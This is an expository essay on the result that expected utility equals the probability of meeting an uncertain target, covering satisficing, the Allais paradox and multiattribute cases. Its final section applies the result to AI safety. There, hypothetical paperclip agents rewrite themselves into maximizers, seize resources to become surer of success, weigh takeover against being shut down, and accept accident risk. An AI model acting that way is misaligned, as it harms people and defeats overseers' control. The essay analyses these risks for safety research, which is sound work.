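# Expected utility as the probability of meeting an uncertain target, and what this means for satisficing AI agents

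## How expected utility becomes the probability of meeting a target

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among options with uncertain outcomes. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. It values an option by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and picks the option with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s for lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to agents who must supply the probabilities themselves.

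Economists usually treat satisficing as the rival of maximizing expected utility. A satisficer sets a standard, called the aspiration level, and settles for an option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. In the 1990s the mathematicians Erio Castagnoli and Marco Li Calzi, later joined by Robert Bordley of General Motors, proved that an expected-utility maximizer behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes its probability of meeting a target it is unsure about, with the utility function serving as the target's probability distribution. This result seems to unite the two ideas, but whether it does or only describes maximizing in other words depends largely on what one means by satisficing. The question matters to decision theorists and to people who hope to build AI agents that do not maximize.

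### Simon's satisficing

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon argued against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the available options, has stable preferences and can compute which option ranks highest. He saw no evidence that people do such computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a cruder scale that assigns 1 to a satisfactory outcome and 0 to any other. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above that as satisfactory.

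Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first satisfactory offer. The aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who starts too high will eventually come down to a price that somebody will pay.

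What the agent gains from all this is a shorter search. Simon tried the method on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each position. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, accordingly define Simon's strategy by two elements, an aspiration level and a search. (In 1955 Simon still wrote "satisfactory"; he began to use the verb "satisfice" a year later.)

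### Three rules that go by one name

Simon's account is clear when each option leads to one known outcome, but when outcomes are random, we have to decide what it means for an option to reach the aspiration level. Under Simon's own rule, an option qualifies only if all of its possible outcomes are satisfactory, though he conceded that no such option may exist. There are three ways to relax the rule, and a small example shows how much they differ.

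Suppose an agent wants an outcome of at least 50 and comes across three options in turn. Option A has a 70% chance of delivering it, option B 90% and option C 80%.

- **Take the first acceptable option.** The agent decides that a 60% chance is good enough, examines the options in the order in which they appear, and stops at A. It never learns about B. Had C come first, it would have taken C.
- **Accept any option that reaches a set level.** This is the threshold satisficer. With the level at 60%, it accepts A, B and C alike, and the rule leaves open which of them it ends up with. Simon described something close to this when he discussed production planning: one can require only that the pay-off exceed a given amount, and then there is no need to find out whether a better plan exists.
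- **Maximize the probability of meeting the target.** This is the target-based agent. It picks B, and it would drop B for an option with a 91% chance.

If the required level rises to 95%, no option is acceptable under the first two rules, but the target-based agent still picks B. Its aspiration level applies only to outcomes. It sets no minimum probability of success and picks the option where that probability is highest. This is the same as maximizing expected value on Simon's two-valued scale, because the expected value of a quantity that is 1 on success and 0 on failure is the probability of success. The agent therefore follows the rule "maximize the expected pay-off", which Simon had listed among the classical procedures he wanted to get away from.

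Some fields nonetheless use the name for this last rule. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied planning problems with random data, in which one objective was to maximize the probability of reaching a level that a firm regards as satisfactory. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, used the word more carefully, describing satisficing as picking the first action that meets a target. They said they would borrow the language of targets "while maintaining the optimizing principle". The equivalence result is about the target-based agent, and it involves no search and no level at which the agent stops.

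### From a fixed target to an uncertain one

The simplest target-based agent has a fixed target. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1988, studied an agent that maximizes its chance of exceeding a fixed critical value. Manski traced the rule to Harald Cramér in 1930 and reported Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that such an agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that equals 1 above the critical value and 0 elsewhere.

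One direction of the link was already known. But a utility function with a single step describes most people poorly, because they care whether they get $16,000 or $25,000. The newer result turns the single step into a smooth curve by making the target uncertain. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a business trying to meet its customers' requirements. A government contractor often has exact specifications, while a commercial firm has to guess what its customers require.

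Two earlier authors had come close to this idea. Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, credit Karl Borch with showing in 1968 that choosing the insurance prospect with the highest probability of survival is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Berhold (1973), in *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions*, pointed out that a distribution function can represent any bounded, increasing utility function, and used this to calculate the sure amount an agent would value as much as a given gamble. According to LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, Borch, Berhold and the pair Castagnoli and Li Calzi all arrived at the idea independently.

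### The derivation

The proof starts with an agent whose utility function U over amounts of money never falls as the amount rises and has a lowest and a highest value.

In expected utility theory, the zero point and unit of a utility function U are arbitrary, much like those of a temperature scale. Adding a constant to U, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change any of the agent's choices. The agent can therefore rescale U so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

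Now look at the rescaled function without thinking of it as utility. It starts at 0, never falls, and ends at 1. Provided it has no awkward jumps (the technical condition is continuity from the right), these are the defining properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives for each amount x the probability that some random quantity is no larger than x. So there is a random quantity T with exactly this distribution:

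P(T ≤ x) = U(x)

Such a target can be built by drawing a number v between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and letting T be the smallest amount whose utility is at least v. Then T is at most x exactly when v is at most U(x), which has probability U(x). The draw is independent of the agent's options, so T satisfies stochastic independence, meaning that learning how an option turned out gives the agent no information about T.

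Call T the target, and say that an outcome x meets the target when x ≥ T. For an option X with a finite list of possible outcomes,

EU(X) = Σ U(x) · P(X = x)

= Σ P(T ≤ x) · P(X = x)

= P(X ≥ T)

The first line is the definition of expected utility. The second replaces each utility with the probability equal to it. The last line sums, over all outcomes x, the probability that the option yields x and x meets the target. This step requires independence, because we can multiply the two probabilities only if the target is independent of the option's outcome. The same argument holds for a continuous range of outcomes, with an integral in place of the sum.

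The argument also works in reverse. If an agent has an uncertain target, independent of its options, and maximizes its chance of meeting that target, we can define U(x) as the probability that x meets the target. The same three lines then show that the agent maximizes expected utility. LiCalzi presents the two agents as two interpretations of one formula. The axioms guarantee that the agent ranks options by averaging some increasing weight function over the outcomes, but he calls them "conspicuously silent" on what the weights mean. We can call the weights utilities or probabilities of success, and we can't tell the two interpretations apart from the agent's choices.

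### A worked example

Let outcomes run from 0 to 100 and let U(x) = √(x/100). U already runs from 0 to 1, so it needs no rescaling. Its slope, 1/(20√x), is the probability density of the target. The density falls as x rises, so low targets are more likely than high ones. The target has a 50% chance of being below 25 and a 10% chance of being below 1.

An agent can choose a sure 36 or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. The expected utility of the sure 36 is √0.36 = 0.6, and that of the gamble is ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5. These are also the probabilities of meeting the target. The sure 36 meets the target whenever it is 36 or less, which happens with probability 0.6. The gamble meets it with probability 0.5, because 100 meets every possible target and 0 meets only a target of exactly 0, which has probability zero. The sure 36 therefore ranks first on both measures, although the gamble has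 the higher average payout, 50 against 36.

If the target were known, the ranking of the same two options would depend on its value. The sure 36 is certain to meet a target of 25 but certain to miss a target of 50, which the gamble meets with probability 0.5. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, offer one way to understand the result for an uncertain target: the agent would like to rank options by their chance of passing some threshold but does not know the right threshold, so it takes the expected value over all of them. The ranking therefore depends on the distribution of targets. If every target between 0 and 100 were equally likely, the sure 36 would score only 0.36 and the gamble would win with 0.5, which is also the ranking a linear utility function implies.

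The 0.6 also has an older meaning. Decision analysts often measure the utility of an outcome by asking a person what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, they would trade for it. The agent in the example would swap a sure 36 for a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of nothing. Bordley and LiCalzi note that some decision theorists already called this number a "preference probability" but kept it apart from real probabilities because no event corresponded to it. The target supplies that event, which is that 36 turns out to be enough.

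### Two theorems and what they assume

The published result comes in two versions, which differ in where the probabilities come from.

In the 1996 version, the probabilities of each lottery are given, as in roulette. Castagnoli and Li Calzi take outcomes to be amounts of money in a closed, bounded interval. They assume that the agent can rank any two lotteries, that its rankings are transitive, and that small changes in a lottery never make its value jump. Their most important assumption is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is unrelated to the independence of the target. It says that if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it must stay indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. These assumptions yield a continuous utility function, which has a highest and a lowest value because the interval is closed and bounded. The derivation then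 needs only the further assumption that the agent prefers more money to less. Castagnoli and Li Calzi extend it to prizes other than money, as long as the agent's ranking of the prizes matches its ranking of getting each of them for sure.

In the 2000 version nobody hands the agent any probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi use Savage's framework, in which the agent chooses among acts and the consequence of an act depends on which state of the world obtains. Savage's first six axioms, P1 to P6, require in rough terms that:

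- the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of acts (P1);
- states in which two acts have the same consequence play no part in comparing them (P2);
- its ranking of consequences does not depend on the event in which they occur (P3);
- which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize (P4);
- it is not indifferent among everything (P5);
- it can divide the states into events as improbable as it likes (P6).

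Savage proved that an agent who obeys these axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility, using a single probability measure over states and a utility function over consequences. Bordley and LiCalzi keep the theorem and relabel the utility function as the distribution of a target. They assume a finite set of consequences for simplicity. If the set is infinite, the theorem needs another axiom, P7, and the utility function is then bounded.

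In their appendix, they define the target on a separate probability space, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 like the one above, and stipulate that this space has nothing in common with the states of the world about which the agent has beliefs. This guarantees independence when one translates a utility function into a target. Independence is not guaranteed when one starts with a real target, such as a customer's requirement, because it may well be correlated with the agent's options, and then the equivalence can fail. Both theorems show only that the choices of an agent obeying the axioms are consistent with its having a target, not that it has one in mind.

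### Unbounded utility, and a number that choices do not fix

The rescaling step needs a utility function with an upper and a lower bound, and many of the functions economists use lack one or both. For example, if x has no upper limit, U(x) = √x eventually exceeds 1 however we rescale it, so it cannot be a probability.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi did not regard this as a special weakness of the target reading, because unbounded utility causes trouble in its own right. Consider a lottery that pays 4 with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4, 64 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Under square-root utility each prize adds exactly 1 to the total, and the expected utility is infinite. A second lottery that pays twice as much in every case is infinite too, and the theory can no longer rank the two. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in the working-paper version of *Expected Utility without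 Utility*, propose to confine outcomes to a bounded range, on the ground that any realistic set of prizes has one. They then rescale within that range:

(U(x) − U(min)) / (U(max) − U(min))

This makes the distribution valid, but the probability of success now depends on the chosen maximum. With a maximum of 100, the sure 36 from the example succeeds with probability 0.6 and the gamble with 0.5. With a maximum of 10,000, the same utility function ranks them in the same order, but the probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.05.

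The difficulty remains when everyone agrees on the range. Replacing U with a + (1 − a)U, where a is between 0 and 1, only shifts and shrinks the scale, so every choice stays the same and the new function is still a valid distribution for a target. It describes an agent that gives probability a to a target so low that even the worst outcome meets it. With a = 0.5, the sure 36 has a success probability of 0.8 and the gamble 0.75. With a = 0.9, the figures are 0.96 and 0.95. Both can be lowered just as easily by supposing that even the best outcome might miss the target.

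Bordley and LiCalzi state that the target's distribution is unique, which is true once we stipulate that the worst outcome always fails and the best always succeeds. This stipulation is a convention that can't be confirmed by observing the agent's choices, because agents with a = 0 and a = 0.9 choose alike in every situation. That is harmless for the target-based agent, which needs only the ranking, but a threshold satisficer needs the probability of success itself. An agent told to accept anything with at least a 0.7 chance of success would reject both the sure 36 and the gamble when a = 0, and accept both when a = 0.5.

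## The case for describing preferences by targets

A utility function and a target distribution describe an agent's choices equally well, so Bordley and LiCalzi treat which one to use as "a question of convenience". They think targets are often more convenient, because people and organizations already set targets and can easily check whether they have met them. LiCalzi adds that the choice of description matters when people violate expected utility theory, because it affects which repairs theorists think of.

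### Asking people for a target

Bordley and LiCalzi propose that an analyst ask people to draw a curve showing how likely different targets are, instead of asking which gambles they would trade for a sure amount. People then only have to think about probabilities. The area under the curve to the left of an amount is the probability that this amount meets the target, and the analyst uses that probability as the amount's utility. The height of the curve corresponds to what economists call marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money.

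Bordley and colleagues give the example of someone saving for retirement. She doesn't know which investment she likes best, but she knows where she wants to live and roughly what living there costs. Suppose she thinks she will need $400,000 with probability 0.2, $500,000 with probability 0.5 and $600,000 with probability 0.3. The utilities of the three amounts are then 0.2, 0.7 and 1. An investment that yields $500,000 for sure has an expected utility of 0.7, and an even chance of $400,000 or $600,000 has an expected utility of 0.6, so she should choose the sure $500,000.

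In this example, however, $399,000 is worth no more to her than nothing, because both are certain to miss the target. Hardly any saver would agree. Her forecast of retirement costs gives the right utility function only if meeting the target is all she cares about. She could redraw the curve to reflect how much she minds falling short, but then it would no longer be a forecast, and drawing it may take as much introspection as answering the questions about gambles.

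Some evidence also suggests that people find uncertain targets hard to handle. In *Experimental Assessment of Utility Functions Induced by Fixed and Uncertain Targets*, Zellner and Abbas (2023) ran four lottery experiments with incentives tied to targets. Participants' choices became less consistent as the target had more possible values, and no experiment used more than four.

### Risk aversion and the status quo

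The agent with square-root utility chose the sure amount over the gamble, and its target was more likely to be low than high. More generally, if the target's probability density falls throughout its range, each extra dollar adds less to the chance of meeting the target than the dollar before it, so the agent is risk-averse.

Many people are risk-averse about gains but take risks to avoid losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people actually choose, by giving utility an S-shaped curve around a reference point, often the status quo. Bordley and LiCalzi get the same curve from a target that is most likely to be near the status quo. Suppose its density peaks at no change and falls in a straight line to zero at a gain of 200 and a loss of 200. The chance of meeting the target is then:

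| Change in wealth | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |

A sure gain of 100 scores 0.875, which is higher than the 0.75 for an even chance of gaining 0 or 200. But a sure loss of 100 scores 0.125, which is lower than the 0.25 for an even chance of losing 0 or 200.

LiCalzi thinks that targets explain people's attitudes to risk, whereas prospect theory only describes the utility curve. However, a falling density for the target and a flattening utility curve are the same mathematical fact, so the target explains the attitude only if we have evidence of the target besides people's choices.

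The most useful part of the account is therefore where it predicts something new. In prospect theory the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest a reason: people can't lose much more than they own, so a target centred on their current wealth stretches further upwards than downwards. If so, experiments may overstate the effect, because most of them use students, who own little. Bordley and LiCalzi have a prediction about time. If people are less sure of their future targets than of their present ones, the curve flattens, and they should be less risk-averse about distant gains and less risk-seeking about distant losses. (Other assumptions about how the target drifts give other results.)

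A fixed target at the status quo would make utility jump there. In *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008) showed that an agent that cares about both outcomes and its overall chance of success maximizes the expected value of a utility function that jumps at its aspiration level. In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven tested for a jump at zero, the status quo, in two experiments and found no support for one with either simple or complex lotteries. If people have a target near the status quo, its exact level is probably uncertain.

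### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which most people violate expected utility theory. Kahneman and Tversky used this version, in which people choose between A and B and then between C and D:

- A: 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, nothing with probability 0.01
- B: 2,400 for sure
- C: 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing
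- D: 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing

They found that 82% chose B and 83% chose C. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring B to A requires 0.34 · U(2,400) to be larger than 0.33 · U(2,500), and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller.

Prospect theory explains this by assuming that people give too much weight to the 1% chance of getting nothing from A. LiCalzi assumes that the offer of a sure 2,400 changes the target, because people start to feel they should get at least that much. In his model, the new target distribution is a weighted average of the old one and the distribution of B, with weight w on B.

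Suppose that at first every target between 0 and 2,500 is equally likely. Then 2,400 meets the target with probability 0.96, and the agent narrowly prefers A, which succeeds with probability 0.9636, to B, which succeeds with probability 0.96. With weight w on B, the chance that 2,400 succeeds rises to 0.96 + 0.04w. The agent switches to B once w exceeds about 0.265. At w = 0.5, for example, B succeeds with probability 0.98 and A with probability 0.9768. If the agent was risk-averse to begin with, a smaller weight is enough. Neither C nor D offers a sure amount, so the target doesn't change in the second choice, and the agent prefers C, which succeeds with probability 0.33, to D, at 0.3264.

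The account is intuitive, but LiCalzi concedes that the updating rule offers many degrees of freedom, and he uses them to fit experimental results. When people chose between a 0.1% chance of 6,000 and a 0.2% chance of 3,000, 73% chose the 6,000. To fit this, he has to give the 6,000 option more than twice the weight of the 3,000 option. For losses, he changes the rule so that exactly meeting the target counts as failure.

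A later paper, *Target-Adjusted Utility Functions and Expected-Utility Paradoxes*, removes much of this freedom by fixing the target at the maximin payoff, the best of the options' worst outcomes. This target is 2,400 in the choice between A and B and 0 in the choice between C and D. The model also explains why the paradox depends on the size of the stakes, and it does well on data from three prominent laboratory experiments.

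In both accounts the target depends on which options are available, so the agent does not maximize one utility function across the two choices. A critic could describe the same behaviour with a utility function that changes with those options, but the target description at least gives a reason for the change.

### Targets that depend on circumstances

So far the target has been independent of how the options turn out. Bordley and LiCalzi think the target model has most to offer when it isn't. One of their examples concerns investors who need a higher return when inflation is high. Suppose that high and low inflation are equally likely, and that two portfolios pay as follows:

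| | High inflation | Low inflation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 6% | 1% | |
| First portfolio | 8% | 2% | 1 |
| Second portfolio | 2% | 8% | 0.5 |

Each portfolio returns 8% or 2% with equal chance, so every utility function of the return alone gives both the same expected utility, ½U(8%) + ½U(2%). But the first is certain to meet the target, while the second meets it only half the time. If we raise the second portfolio's returns to 9% and 3%, every utility function that rises with the return ranks it first, but its chance of meeting the target is still 0.5.

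The equivalence with ordinary expected utility fails when the target and the outcome are statistically dependent. The usual remedy is a utility function that also depends on the state of the world. To measure one, an analyst has to ask, for example, how much better an 8% return is under high inflation than under low inflation. Bordley and LiCalzi expect people to find it easier to name a target for each state. The analyst then only has to average the chances of success across the states.

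We can sometimes restore the equivalence by describing the outcomes differently. If inflation is either 5% or zero, subtracting it from the target gives a real target of about 1% in both states. The first portfolio then returns about 3% or 2% in real terms, and the second about −3% or 8%. An ordinary utility function of real returns that jumps at 1% ranks the first portfolio higher. An expected-utility theorist might fairly say that the outcomes should have been measured in real terms from the start.

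The equivalence can also survive when people adapt their targets to what is on offer. Suppose someone starts with an independent target T* and moves part of the way towards the outcome X of the option she is judging:

T = aX + (1 − a)T*, with a below 1

Then X is at least T exactly when X is at least T*, so the adjustment has no effect on her choices.

But there is no general recipe of this kind, and a model that allows every kind of dependence rules out almost nothing. If each option can have its own target, related to its outcome in any way, we can give the options whatever chances of success we like. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this general version "unmanageable". They suggest requiring that a small change in a lottery changes its target by even less, and show that this leads to a generalization of expected utility theory that Mark Machina published in 1982.

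### Several people

When a group has to decide, Bordley and LiCalzi first ask whether its members share a target. For example, three executives might put their company's lowest acceptable pre-tax profit at 8% to 12%, 9% to 11%, and 10% to 14%. They are all estimating the same thing, so they can compare evidence and, if they still disagree, average their probabilities. From their utility functions alone, you couldn't tell whether the executives disagreed about a common target or wanted different things.

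If each member has a separate target and the targets are independent of one another, the group can aim to satisfy everybody. The chance that an outcome x does so is the product of the individual chances:

U(x) = U₁(x) · U₂(x) · … · Uₙ(x)

The group could also aim to satisfy at least one member. An outcome that meets one person's target with probability 0.6 and another's with probability 0.5 satisfies both with probability 0.3 and at least one with probability 0.8.

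The product rule needs more information than people's choices contain. Suppose one plan meets the targets of two colleagues with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and another meets them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The rule ranks the second plan higher, by 0.20 to 0.18. If we replace the second colleague's utility U with 0.5 + 0.5U, that person's choices stay the same, but the probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.6 and 0.7, and the first plan ranks higher, by 0.54 to 0.35. The rule therefore works only if the probabilities come from a source other than choices, such as forecasts of real requirements, or if everyone accepts a convention about which outcomes count as certain failure and certain success.

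### Several attributes

The product rule also applies to one person who cares about several things and wants each to meet its own independent target. Engineers use the same formula for a system that works only if all its parts work. Other systems need only one working part, and many combine the two patterns. Bordley and LiCalzi's example is a house that is worth buying if the price is reasonable, or if both the location and the facilities are good enough. If the three targets are independent, and the house meets them with probability 0.5 for price, 0.6 for location and 0.5 for facilities, then location and facilities are both good enough with probability 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. The house is therefore worth buying with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.3) = 0.65.

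In *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, Bordley and Kirkwood (2004) developed this into a method for measuring preferences. They recommend it where other people's decisions largely determine the outcome, as in new product development. The method also generalizes common forms of goal programming, a planning technique that sets a goal for each objective.

With more than one attribute, however, targets can't represent every increasing utility function. Suppose a commuter gives a value of 0.9 to having only a car, 0.9 to having only a good bus service, 1 to having both and 0 to having neither. If each attribute has to meet its own target, the first value means there is a 90% chance that she doesn't need the bus, and the second means there is a 90% chance that she doesn't need the car. There must then be at least an 80% chance that she needs neither, so having neither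 should be worth at least 0.8 rather than 0.

A defender of targets can reply that the rule should require only one of the two, since this commuter needs only one. That works here, but *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that even the more flexible target rules cannot represent all utility functions with several attributes. The paper advises caution, though the equivalence still holds for some well-known classes of these functions. Work on the method continues. *Robust multilinear target-based decision analysis considering high-dimensional interactions* (Feng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a target-based function that allows for interactions between attributes.

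### A fixed target for each option

Managers usually give their staff a fixed target, and this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company's utility function is √(x/100) and it tells a manager to earn at least 33. One project will earn between 50 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and another will earn between 40 and 60, again with every amount equally likely. Both are certain to reach 33, so the target gives the manager no reason to prefer the first, even though its expected utility is 0.86 and the second's is 0.71.

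*Normative target-based decision making* (Abbas and Matheson, 2005) solves this with the aspiration equivalent, the fixed target that an option meets with a probability equal to its expected utility. The first project's aspiration equivalent is about 57, because the project has a 0.86 chance of earning at least that much. A manager who picks the project most likely to reach its own aspiration equivalent also maximizes the company's expected utility. When a better project turns up, the target rises. In an example from Abbas and Matheson's *Utility-Probability Duality*, a manager's revenue target rises from $3 million to $4.1 million while the company's attitude to risk stays the same.

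The method assumes that the manager and the company agree on the probabilities. The company must also know its utility function before it can set any targets, so the method is a way to delegate decisions but does not replace utility. Abbas and Matheson interpret a rescaled utility function as a record of the person's preferences between gambles, rather than a description of beliefs about a target. They want to keep preferences separate from beliefs about what will happen.

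### Whether people have such targets

Castagnoli and Li Calzi consider three possible uncertain targets for an ordinary person choosing between lotteries. The target could be a threshold that the person doesn't know exactly. It could be what the person would get by not taking part, such as the wages a student gives up to join an experiment. Or it could be the prize that someone in their position might fairly expect. Castagnoli and Li Calzi admit that none of the three seems "completely convincing", though they find all of them more illuminating than the usual accounts of what utility measures. With the third target, the equivalence with expected utility also may not hold, because people may base their idea of a fair prize on the lotteries they are offered.

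When the target is independent, choices alone can't show whether a person is trying to meet a target or maximizing expected utility, so the evidence has to come from asking people about their targets and checking whether their answers predict their choices. *Aspirations as reference points* reports an experiment in which 172 people stated an aspiration and then made six risky choices in a row. The aspiration was their main reference point in the early choices, but their starting wealth became the main one later.

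*(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments* (Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, 2016) studied whether stating aspirations helps people decide. In the experiment, 302 students at Luiss University in Rome each faced 18 investment problems twice. They divided a sum between a safe bond and a risky asset that became worthless in a slump. They received either €14 or €4, and the investment affected only their chance of getting the €14.

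Two of the four groups chose an investment. The other two first had to state what chance of €14 would satisfy them in a boom and in a slump. In each case, they received exactly the chance they had stated if the investment offered at least that much, and no chance if it offered less.

Between 77% and 83% of the investments met both aspirations, depending on the group and the round. But participants rarely asked for the full chance that their investment offered, so they lost some of it. They also chose worse investments. Their expected chance of winning was 14 to 15 percentage points below the best available, compared with 7 to 8 points below in the groups that only chose investments.

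This is weak evidence against the idea that targets make decisions easier. The groups that stated aspirations had to make three decisions instead of one, under a harsh payment rule. They also stated aspirations for a probability of success, which is the standard a threshold satisficer sets, while Bordley and LiCalzi ask people only for a target outcome.

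## Whether an agent that maximizes its chance of success is a satisficer

Bordley and LiCalzi say that an agent that maximizes its chance of success is not a satisficer, since they keep the optimizing principle. People who want a satisficing AI hope that it will do a job adequately and then leave the world alone. The question for safety is therefore what a target-based agent does once success is already very likely.

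### Armstrong's argument

The best-known objection to satisficing AI comes from a LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011). Armstrong imagined an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose aspiration level is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9, which meets its aspiration level, whereas a maximizer would go on to use up the universe.

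Armstrong argued that a satisficer that can rewrite its own code would not remain a satisficer. A maximizer always takes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so putting a maximizer in charge yields at least as much expected utility. Becoming a maximizer is therefore one way for the satisficer to reach the level of expected utility it requires. It is also the easy way if rewriting itself is simple and the alternative is a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers, unless somebody writes extremely good rules against their turning themselves into maximizers.

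Some commenters replied that an agent that already expects to reach its level gains nothing by rewriting itself. That seems right, but the agent also has no reason not to, so its behaviour depends on an unspecified tie-breaking rule. The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, which is already a problem, but it doesn't show that satisficers generally prefer to do so.

The people in the thread also meant different agents by "satisficer". With x as the number of paperclips, there are three:

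- An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(x, 9). Divided by 9, this function rises evenly from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so it is the distribution of a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 9.
- An agent whose utility is 1 if it has at least nine paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has a fixed target of 9.
- An agent that is content once the expected value of x reaches 9. This is Armstrong's agent, a threshold satisficer, and the equivalence result does not cover it.

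### Two cases from the thread

One commenter proposed a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none. The expected number of paperclips is 10, so the threshold satisficer finds the gamble acceptable, and a paperclip maximizer prefers it to a sure 9. The gamble is almost worthless to both target-based agents, because 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meet the target no better than nine do. This gives them good reason not to become paperclip maximizers, which would take the gamble.

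A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the threshold satisficer really must rewrite itself as a maximizer to reach its level. Sally, a satisficer with a level of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because they satisfy her, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expectation to 9 and meets her level.

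| | Uniform target, 0 to 9 | Fixed target of 9 | Threshold satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 9 paperclips | 1 | 1 | accepts (9 expected) |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | accepts (10 expected) |
| Game show, taking the 9 | 0.944 | 0.5 | rejects (8.5 expected) |
| Game show, holding out for 10 | 0.944 | 0.5 | accepts (9 expected) |

The target-based agents are indifferent between the two ways of playing. With the uniform target, 8 paperclips score 8/9 and both 9 and 10 score 1, so either way of playing averages 0.944. With the fixed target, losing the toss scores 0 and winning it scores 1 either way.

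The game also shows why no target can represent Sally. She is equally content with a sure 9 and a sure 10, but given a coin flip between 9 and 8 and one between 10 and 8, she rejects one and accepts the other. That violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which the 1996 theorem assumes.

Another commenter noted that Sally could avoid the rewriting by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. In this game it has to, because 9 is the highest expected total available. If the level were 8.5, both strategies would be good enough.

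### When success is already likely

The only reason the rewriting argument doesn't apply to target-based agents is that they are maximizers from the start. They maximize their probability of success, which can't exceed 1 but can always get a little closer to it.

Suppose an agent with a fixed target of nine paperclips believes it has just built nine, but may have miscounted. In this invented example, its probability of success is 0.99 if it stops now, 0.999 if it recounts, and 0.9999 if it seizes more resources to build spares and guard them. A target-based agent seizes the resources, because doing so adds 0.0009 to its probability of success compared with recounting. A threshold satisficer with a level of 0.95 accepts all three options, so it may stop, but its rule doesn't require it to.

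Armstrong's post mentions that an agent with bounded utility might "obsessively count" its paperclips. When a commenter suggested penalizing any surplus, so that exactly nine would be best, the reply was that the agent would take over the universe to build ever more sophisticated ways of checking the count. Making the target uncertain doesn't help, because any reduction in the risk of falling short still raises the chance of success.

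A bounded goal does make an agent less willing to gamble on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Suppose an attempt to seize resources has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding 10³⁰ paperclips, and otherwise people shut the AI down and scrap its work. A paperclip maximizer expects 10²⁴ paperclips from the attempt, so it makes it. The target-based agent has a 0.000001 chance of meeting its target if it makes the attempt and a 0.99 chance if it stops, so it stops. One commenter similarly argued that trying to take over the world arouses opposition, so an agent with modest needs might do better with modest requests. But this protection depends on people being able to defeat the AI, so it disappears once a seizure would almost certainly work.

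### Side effects as a second target

An obvious reply is that we gave the agent the wrong objective. If we care about side effects, we can make limiting them part of success. The agent must then meet two targets, at least nine paperclips and side effects below some limit. If the two are independent for each option, the probability of meeting both is the product of their probabilities. The table adds a fourth option, a second factory with a small risk of a serious accident.

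| | Nine paperclips | Side effects within limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Recount | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Seize resources | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Build a second factory | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9994 |

With the second target, the agent avoids the seizure, which now has by far the lowest score. But it builds the factory, accepting a 1-in-2,000 risk of a serious accident to be slightly surer of nine paperclips, because a missing paperclip and a serious accident count equally as failure.

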